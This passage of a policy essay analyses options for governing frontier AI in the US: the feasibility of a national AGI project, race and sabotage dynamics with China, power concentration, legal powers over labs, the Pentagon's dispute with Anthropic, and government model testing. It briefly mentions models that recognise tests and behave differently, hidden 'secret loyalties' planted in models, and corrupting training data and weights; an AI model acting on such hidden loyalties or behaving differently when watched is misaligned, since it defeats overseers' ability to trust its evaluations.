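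| A run of 100 days | 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Utilisation: the share of their top speed that chips reach | 0.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Less precise numbers, which chips process twice as fast | 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The result is about 300 times the compute of Grok 3 and 5,700 times that of GPT-4. Berg and Ho put it about two years ahead of the existing trend. If spending matched the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the result would be half as large. A second method, which projects Nvidia's American sales and allocates nearly all the chips to one project, yields 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between the two methods' estimates.

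Every assumption in the calculation favours the project. It assumes that all the chips work on one run, that their price does not rise when the government tries to buy most of them, and that no war over Taiwan interrupts the supply. It also assumes that the engineers skip most of the intermediate runs that labs use to find faults before committing more chips, although Berg and Ho acknowledge that this step is slow.

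The budget has turned out to be the smallest difficulty, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest three times as much in 2026. A government could still help by pooling compute. Berg and Ho expect pooling to provide four to five times more compute, which is roughly equal to one year's growth, since they estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year.

Gaining a year would be valuable when rivals are only seven to nine months behind, but the gain comes only once. After that, the project can grow no faster than the supply of chips. Pooled chips would also stop serving the customers who now help to pay for them. And the project would have only one management team. Two teams with identical chips can progress at very different speeds, depending on whom they hire and which experiments they choose, and competition between labs shows which team is doing better.

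Electricity is a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho suggest. They calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They start from 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100 chips, add 10% for cooling and other overheads, and assume that chips become 40% more efficient each year. Then they multiply by the 0.4 utilisation factor. This step is doubtful, because the factor measures how much arithmetic a chip completes, and a chip waiting for data still draws a large part of its power.

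Without the 0.4 multiplier, Berg and Ho's power requirement rises from 7.4 GW to 18.5 GW. If the chips drew 80% of their maximum power, it would be about 15 GW. Berg and Ho note that companies planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired generation in 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but not 15 or 18.5 GW. They also suggest enlarging the site at Abilene, Texas, where developers planned about 3.4 GW. Expanding it to 18.5 GW would take nearly 10% of the state's generating capacity, compared with 2 to 3% for expanding it to 7.4 GW.

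In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 0.95 GW. The project would need eight times that power on Berg and Ho's figure, or about twenty times without the utilisation factor. A run of this size at one site by the end of 2027 no longer looks feasible. Spreading it over several sites would make the power easier to find, and Berg and Ho deliberately chose a single site as the hardest case. But the three years of spending they assumed would have had to start in 2025 to meet that date. A project that began in January 2027 would finish around the end of 2029. It would get better chips for its money, but it would finish close to when Berg and Ho expected private developers to reach the same scale anyway.

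### Would China do the same?

Aschenbrenner thinks the Chinese Communist Party will probably start a formidable AGI effort of its own. Harris and Harris see China's announced investment in AI infrastructure, about $250 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, as a possible first move towards a national superintelligence strategy. By late 2026, however, China was still steering competing private labs and had not merged them.

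A single American project could lengthen the United States' lead over China. Davidson and Hadshar describe a paradox in which speeding up now could mean less of a race later, because the further ahead the United States is, the longer it can stop without being overtaken when AI becomes dangerous. Suppose it is eight months ahead and pooling its chips gains it another twelve, for a lead of twenty months. If China responded by pooling its own chips and also gained twelve months, the lead would return to eight months, and both countries would reach the dangerous stage a year earlier.

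Export controls would not necessarily stop China from gaining by pooling its labs' chips. The gain depends on how scattered the chips are among labs, and a small stock can be as scattered as a large one. China could also respond to a single American project by trying harder to steal American model weights or by blockading Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

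A government project might not use even a secure lead to pause development. Congress would have paid for the project to beat China, and the project's director would then have to ask for a pause while China caught up. Davidson and Hadshar think this could make a pause politically harder for a government project than for several companies, even if the project was further ahead.

### Who should hold the power?

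Aschenbrenner argues that a chief executive should not control superintelligence, just as nobody would let one command the nuclear arsenal. Like Gibbons, he points to the restraints on a government, such as officers who refuse unlawful orders, and stresses how long they have lasted. OpenAI's special governing board, by contrast, collapsed at its first test. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders, so that Congress would know more about the project than it did about the atomic bomb. Harris and Harris want a chain of command, like the one for nuclear weapons, in which no person or small group can act alone.

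This is a good argument for public authority over AI, but a government can have authority without being the only developer. The restraints on a government also depend on its need for people who can refuse to help. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner warns that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without the employees' cooperation, because AI would already be doing most of their work. A president whose AI systems had replaced analysts, police and soldiers would be in the same position, because officers could no longer block an order by refusing to carry it out.

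Davidson and Hadshar explain three ways in which a single project concentrates power. It removes the competitors who have the skill and the motive to expose misconduct. It leaves everyone else with weaker AI, because a monopolist has less reason to sell its best product quickly and cheaply. It is also closely tied to one administration. Several labs would cooperate with the government too, but a president would have less time for each.

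Critics of a single project worry particularly about *secret loyalties*, which are hidden instructions that make an AI serve one person or group. Someone could install these in the project's models, and few independent experts would be able to find them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improves itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having planned it.

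Careful design could limit this power. The project might only pretrain models and test their safety, leaving private companies to adapt them and compete for customers. Congress could forbid the project from lobbying, buying political advertising or investing in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would hold once the project had become very powerful. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to its rivals, but a monopoly has no rivals, so only rules would discourage it from doing the same.

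Even if several projects continue, one of them might automate its research and leave the others far behind. Davidson and Hadshar propose requiring the leading project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. This would keep the rivals competitive, but it would also give spies more places to steal from.

They conclude that a single project would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power, but say they are very uncertain. Their conclusion partly depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) is below 10%. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept more concentrated power in return for fewer reckless competitors.

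Yet Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider loss of control the default outcome and still oppose a national project. They rate its risk of misuse by outsiders as low, because one project can apply safeguards centrally and few people would have its models. They rate the risks of lost control, war and permanent authoritarian rule as high. The project would have to succeed at seven things:

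- keep its lead over other countries
- keep its models from terrorists
- avoid a war
- overcome technical limits
- keep its AI under control
- turn better AI into a decisive advantage
- prevent its own leaders from seizing power

A plan with seven necessary steps needs very good odds at each one. If each step had a 90% chance of success and the steps were independent, the chance of achieving all seven would be only 48%. The steps are not really independent, and 90% is just an example.

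### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would never let a Manhattan Project for AI finish. China's leaders would have strong reason to stop an American project, because its success would put China at the mercy of the United States, and losing control of the AI would endanger everyone, including China. The project would be impossible to hide from them, because a huge computing site in the desert is visible from space and many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens.

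A rival would have several options short of war. It could first spy on the project, then use insiders or hackers to corrupt training data and weights in ways that look like ordinary faults. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, and finally to missile strikes. Burying the data centre would be a poor defence, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still get in. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each country holds back because it expects the others to disable any attempt at dominance.

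MAIM lacks some of what made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody has agreed how capable an AI project must be to justify an attack. A damaged training run can start again from a saved copy. China might hesitate to attack a project on American soil, even if it feared the project, because the United States is a nuclear power and could retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to reduce these dangers by making clear what they would do at each stage and by building data centres far from cities.

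Deterrence by sabotage also requires a project to be secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival states to watch and damage it, as Barnett and Scher point out. This conflicts directly with the argument about stolen weights, because any improvement that protected an American project from Chinese spies would make it harder for China to know that the project was harmless, or to stop it.

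Hendrycks and colleagues believe that relations between the leading AI powers already follow Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. But in 2026 Anthropic openly published how much of its AI research Claude was leading, which suggests otherwise. If China feared that American AI would give the United States a decisive advantage, it would have reason to sabotage Anthropic or OpenAI as well as a government project. The main difference is that a state project's purpose would be public. A company can say that it is building a product for customers, but the government could not say that about a programme Congress had funded to win a race for superintelligence.

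### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions advocates use to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. A race makes sense only if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and states act rationally to survive. But a rational rival that expects the United States to gain such an advantage has every reason to attack first. A race therefore raises the risk of war between great powers. It also leaves less time to work out how to keep the AI under control, and a successful project would give its leaders enough power to threaten liberal democracy at home.

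Katzke and Futerman distinguish a *prisoner's dilemma* from a *trust dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other did too, and races only because it can't be sure the other will. They think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because a side that races alone and wins still risks war and losing control of the AI.

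Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race on both sides at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds, and inspections could raise the government's confidence to that level. But if the government valued racing alone at 5, racing would be better however confident it was that the rival would hold back.

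The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore largely about what happens to a country that races alone and wins. He thinks a comfortable lead would give it time to make its AI safe, which puts the value of winning closer to 5. Katzke and Futerman think it would probably face an attack or lose control of its AI first. Nobody can settle this by experiment, but the Manhattan Project showed how cautious a state project can be. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of its scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the danger lower. No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence, but Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to apply roughly the same limit.

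Katzke and Futerman conclude that international cooperation is preferable and achievable. A trust dilemma makes agreement possible, but each side must still check that the other has stopped. In 2026 the United States and China had no system for checking this for AI.

### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States build frontier AI together with its allies and the leading companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and partner countries that share the costs. Partners that pay more get more of the technology and earlier deliveries. The AI partnership would start with a pilot, in which members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster in the United States and train a frontier model there. If the pilot succeeded, they would build larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private and national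 projects.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, resistance to misuse, avoiding hostile competition and keeping the peace, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, but he gives specific reasons for them. Allies make much of what the project needs, including ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's chips. A surprise attack would be harder to plan in secret if several governments had to agree to it, so China would have less to fear. The members would also have to tell one another when a training run was starting and how large it would be, and they could share some of that information with China to reassure it.

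Belfield's cost argument has weakened since he made it. He expected training runs to become too expensive for almost any company, and thought the chance to split the cost would attract governments. By 2026 private companies were spending more than he had thought likely, and the labs could raise most of the money that allied governments would offer from other sources. The F-35 is also a mixed precedent, because it is notorious for delays and overspending.

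The harder problem is who would make the project's decisions. Belfield expects the US government to make them and only inform or consult its partners, because voting could lead to deadlock. But then the project would owe much of its legitimacy to countries that could only complain or leave, and leaving would be difficult for East Asian allies that depend on American troops. Aschenbrenner, who also wants a coalition of democracies, cites the secret Quebec Agreement, under which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their atomic research and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Britain handed over research and scientists, but after the war the United States denied it access to the bomb. Allies would be wise to ask for a firmer agreement this time. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers how to design a broader project.

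### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that investors worldwide be able to buy shares in them. The host government would still regulate the companies and could stop an unsafe product or training run, but it would promise not to seize them or impose confiscatory taxes. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% each. Rival countries would profit from an American success, which might make them a little less desperate to win or to sabotage the American effort. Bostrom argues that property law is older and better tested than any institution governments could quickly create for AGI.

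Bostrom also thinks his model would be fairer than a national project, and supports this with the *Gini coefficient*, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they alone shared a national project equally, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that ownership of the world's shares has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

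The comparison holds better for profits than for power. In a national project, a poor American has one vote, the same as a rich American. In Bostrom's model, that person might have no shares, and many people elsewhere would have none. His example also includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, so control could be far more concentrated than ownership. Anthropic's stock market listing, for example, let outside investors share in the profits, as Bostrom wants, but gave them very little control.

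The promise not to seize the companies is the weakest part of the proposal. Bostrom would strengthen it with treaties, data centres abroad and even remote switches that would let a group of countries shut down American data centres if the US government broke the promise. A government that believed AI would decide the next war would be very unlikely to accept such switches on its own soil. It would also be reluctant to let a rival buy a fifth of one of the companies. Without these measures, foreign investors would have to rely on American courts and goodwill, and they would have most reason to doubt both when AGI was close.

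Bostrom concedes that shares would not persuade China to give up its own AI efforts, and that fast progress might require government representatives inside the company or a formal partnership. He intends open investment only for the period before full superintelligence. Its main practical advantage is that it needs no public money and little new organisation, since he regards the present system as a rough version of it. A government could start by supervising existing companies better, whereas an allied partnership would need years of negotiation.

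## How the US government can compel a private lab

The US government can give a private lab orders without owning it, under laws that deal with wartime factories, exports, foreign threats, patents and military suppliers. Congress did not write these laws with AI in mind. In 2026 officials used two of them against Anthropic, threatened to use a third, and influenced when two new models reached the public.

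### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president make a company accept a defence contract and fill it before its other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. People who wilfully disobey risk a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In March 2020 President Trump used the Act to make General Motors build ventilators. The government could use it to get chips or a lab's computing capacity before other customers.

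It is much less clear that the Act could force a lab to change its product. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. A lab could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms and that a model retrained without its usual restrictions is a new product. jhallard adds that officials could specify exactly what they wanted from a ventilator, but not from such a model. No court has decided the question.

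The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report on their safety tests and security. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials can learn about a dangerous model from reports like these, but the reporting requirement does not let them stop it.

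### Exports, emergencies and secrecy

Under US export controls, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national in the United States. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect, and courts have little power to review the decision. In 2022 it used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of its best AI chips to China. A rule from January 2025 would have extended licensing to the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Export controls could therefore keep weights in the country, but they are a poor tool for stopping a release to Americans, and they do not cover published technology. The department has also generally treated the use of software over the internet as a service, not an export.

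Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a threat largely from abroad can block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. This could cut a lab off from foreign investors, customers or suppliers. The Act does not cover purely domestic business, and it exempts "informational materials". In 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped Trump from banning TikTok, and a lab could argue that the exemption also applies to a model's answers.

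*Secrecy orders* come from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If a defence agency believes publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office can withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. The order lasts a year but is renewable, and the inventor can claim compensation. But it applies only to patent applications, and labs usually keep their most valuable methods as trade secrets. Officials cannot simply classify those methods, because the classification system covers only information the government owns, produces or controls. Congress has never extended the "restricted data" rules of 1946, which cover nuclear weapons, to AI.

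### Seizure and its price

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills just before a strike was due to begin. The Supreme Court stopped him in June by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and the majority held that a commander in chief could not take private factories at home to prevent a strike. Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson, in an opinion that later courts have often followed, wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

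Congress has sometimes authorised seizures. A 1916 law let the president take over transport in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used it to take over the railways in December 1917. Congress then guaranteed the owners an annual payment based on the railways' average operating income over three earlier years. During the Second World War, other laws allowed the government to seize factories that refused war orders or stopped work because of a labour dispute. In most cases the existing managers kept running the plant, and the owners got it back. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the head of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office after he defied an order from the War Labor Board.

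The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, still in force, lets the president place a compulsory order for "articles or materials" for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses. Truman's lawyers admitted in 1952 that he had not met its conditions. The section is probably the closest thing the government has to a power to seize a lab, but nobody has tested whether a model is an article or whether a rented data centre is the lab's plant.

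The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", usually the market value, when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that such property can include trade secrets, so the government would probably have to pay even if it only copied a lab's weights. Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion at its November share offering, over five times the annual federal research budget. The duty to pay would not prevent a seizure, since owners often have to claim the money afterwards. But the government usually owes nothing when it only restricts what a lab may do with its property, which gives officials a financial reason to control a lab rather than own it.

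### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a version of Claude for national security work in March 2025. That July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it had to rely on the contract to enforce these limits.

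In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a promise to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had never addressed. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

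Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

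Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, under two statutes.

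The official case against Anthropic was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the military would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that the company wanted a role in approving operations, citing its suggestion that officers call it in real time to request an exception. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation became final, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

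### One ruling for each side

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. The district court in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In explaining the refusal, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

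The courts then reached opposite results, partly because the laws use different words.

| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the supplier might do | Sabotage, malicious changes, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious changes, taking data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
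| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | To deal with a contract dispute |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had denied it a hearing. By then the Pentagon had conceded that Anthropic could not access Claude once it was running on military systems. Its remaining fear was that the company might tamper with a future version before delivery, which almost any software supplier could do. Lin also found that the wrong official had assessed the risk, and she found no evidence that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, as the statute requires. But she rejected Anthropic's argument, based on *Youngstown*, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional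 powers. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit's majority, accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". He held that the question under the second statute was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority counted training Claude to refuse some tasks as manipulating the product. It also allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing every use.

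The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or hostile acts, as the words around it do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* shows how far the majority's reading could go. A software company might count as a risk because it can cut off a customer for not paying, or because it can send out updates. Henderson's reading is more convincing because the definition hardly limits whom the Pentagon can exclude if ordinary features of commercial software meet it.

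The two courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same emails. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for its opinions. Lin thought officials were willing to deal quietly once they had punished the company in public. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity supports Lin's view, because a dispute about military uses of Claude gave the Pentagon no reason to stop a supplier from using Claude for unrelated work. The government's own lawyers conceded that no statute authorised that part of his order.

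The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves one designation in force. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Whether a contractor may use Claude in its own accounts department is less clear, so some may drop it altogether. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

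### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Reportedly after a warning from Amazon, officials believed they had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get round a model's safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic said the government had given it no evidence or details. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

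The essay was written while the restriction was still in force and could not establish who had the legal authority to impose it. It infers that the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency were involved, and describes cloud providers, labs and the White House improvising a decision together. None of the powers described above obviously fits, since the Defense Production Act mainly speeds up deliveries and export controls apply to foreigners. The restriction later ended without settling who has the final say when a lab considers a model ready and officials disagree.

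OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 that year at the government's request. A lab can legally refuse such a request, but every lab had seen what happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon four months before the Fable 5 restriction. Early government access to new models is voluntary under the June executive order, but the Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believed officials expected both early access and regular consultation before major launches.

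Informal pressure is quicker than a formal order and lets officials respond to a danger that no statute covers, but it leaves a lab with little to challenge in court. Anthropic could contest its designation because the Pentagon had to name a statute, write down its reasons and produce its records. Lin concluded from those records that the reasons were a pretext. If a lab agrees to wait, officials never have to explain their reasons, and the public cannot tell whether the danger was real.

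### Customers, suppliers and the cloud

The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic gave it little leverage, because the contract was worth at most about $50 million every six months, or 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on commercial activity was far more dangerous to the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. They also collect nearly half of Anthropic's revenue through their marketplaces and own many of the computers that Claude runs on. If Hegseth had enforced the ban as he worded it, they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The government could have crippled Anthropic this way without paying any compensation.

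The threat affected Anthropic's business even though the San Francisco court blocked it within a month. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

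In jhallard's scenario, this kind of conflict frightens investors so badly that the lab falls behind and needs a government bailout. Anthropic's record share offering, by contrast, succeeded in November with one designation still in force. The day after its shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the courts had removed the most dangerous measure by then, and few labs have as many civilian customers. A start-up that depended on defence work would probably have had to give in.

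Cloud companies also have power over AI labs, because they store the weights, can see signs of misuse, and can cut off a lab's computing if it breaks its contract. The Cairo Review suggests that they may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. Officials who want to stop a model might find it easier to persuade Amazon than to win a lawsuit against Anthropic, particularly if Amazon wants to protect its own government contracts. But Amazon also invests in Anthropic and builds its own AI models, so it is not neutral when it warns about a model.

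### A vendor's veto or a lawful refusal

The Pentagon's best argument is that a company that chooses which lawful military operations to support is making a decision that belongs to elected officials. The problem is worse with AI than with most weapons, because training can build the company's preferences into the product. At a court hearing reported in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said the fear was that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" instead of merely objecting. A model that refused an instruction during a battle could also endanger soldiers.

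This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model. Anthropic never claimed a right to keep the contract, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Hegseth said that many others were willing. The Pentagon can also test each new version of Claude before using it and find many of the tasks the model will refuse. Unlike a saboteur, a supplier that announces its limits before the sale lets the buyer choose whether to accept them.

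Anthropic argues that the designation punishes companies for refusing a contract term. The harm could extend beyond Anthropic, because engineers often know best where a system is unreliable, and they will be slower to warn the military if a warning could cost their employer its business. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed by technology industry groups, objects to "pretextual" national security findings in disputes over commercial terms. Michael added to the concern when he later told CNBC that Anthropic prohibited weapons development and battlefield management, although the court record shows that it had agreed to drop everything except its two limits.

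The argument against Anthropic would be stronger if the government had no other supplier. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, and Hegseth demanded up to six more months of service just after calling the company a security risk. If the military could not replace one lab's model, or if every leading lab refused the same use, a company's terms could limit national defence. Congress could then decide whether that use was important enough to require by law, and the public would know which uses of AI the government was insisting on.

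## What an overseer needs to know and who could find it out

A government can use its powers over a private lab sensibly only if it knows what the lab is doing. An overseer needs to know about large training runs, what new models can do before they are released, which models the lab uses internally, how well it protects its model weights, and any incidents in which a model causes harm or gets around its limits. The labs hold nearly all of this information, and competition gives them a reason to keep it to themselves. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says expert briefings to policymakers are infrequent and usually "high-level and sanitized". It notes that the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against hackers still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after other organisations did.

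### Large training runs

A large training run is the earliest sign that a more capable model is on its way. A lab has to arrange the chips and electricity months ahead, so it can tell the government how much compute it plans to use. Laws usually set a compute threshold. President Biden's revoked order and California's current law set it at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵.

A threshold like this is convenient because a lab can calculate a run's compute before training starts. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, regards it as a screen, not a definition of risk. A lab can keep its training just under the threshold, and better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less compute. If the compute needed for a given model fell by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, and its developer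 would no longer have to report it. Reinforcement learning after the main run can also add abilities with relatively little extra compute.

Officials can check a lab's reports against other evidence. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rents, and nobody can hide a data centre that draws a gigawatt. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the chips in it are training a new model or serving customers, so an inspector would also need records from the lab or its cloud provider.

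### What a model can do before its release

Labs test their own models and publish many of the results, but they choose the tests and earn more if they release the model quickly. Government testers don't have that incentive. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. This matters because a tester whose requests are all refused learns how well the safeguards work, but not what someone could do with stolen weights.

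Government tests can still miss a great deal. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute warned that tests with small computing budgets can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agent that fails at a task on a small budget may succeed on a larger one, so it is much easier to prove that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. And a lab may keep training a model after the tests, so that customers get a slightly different version from the one tested.

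The main federal arrangement for early testing is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The process is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise a licensing requirement. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses could fall outside it.

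CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalised the framework's details in August but had not published them by 10 September. De Mooy accepts that the tests themselves should be secret, but thinks a developer should be able to predict whether its model will face a review. For decades, the government has published export-control thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its own assessments classified. She also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviews, how long it takes and what it decides. Without them, neither Congress nor the public can tell whether the reviews find anything.

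### CAISI and the AI Security Institute

CAISI can test models from all the leading American labs, but it has little money. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's funds at about $15 million by adding part of a federal loan. The British AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

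This probably explains why published comparisons differ. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which fits the $15 million figure, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

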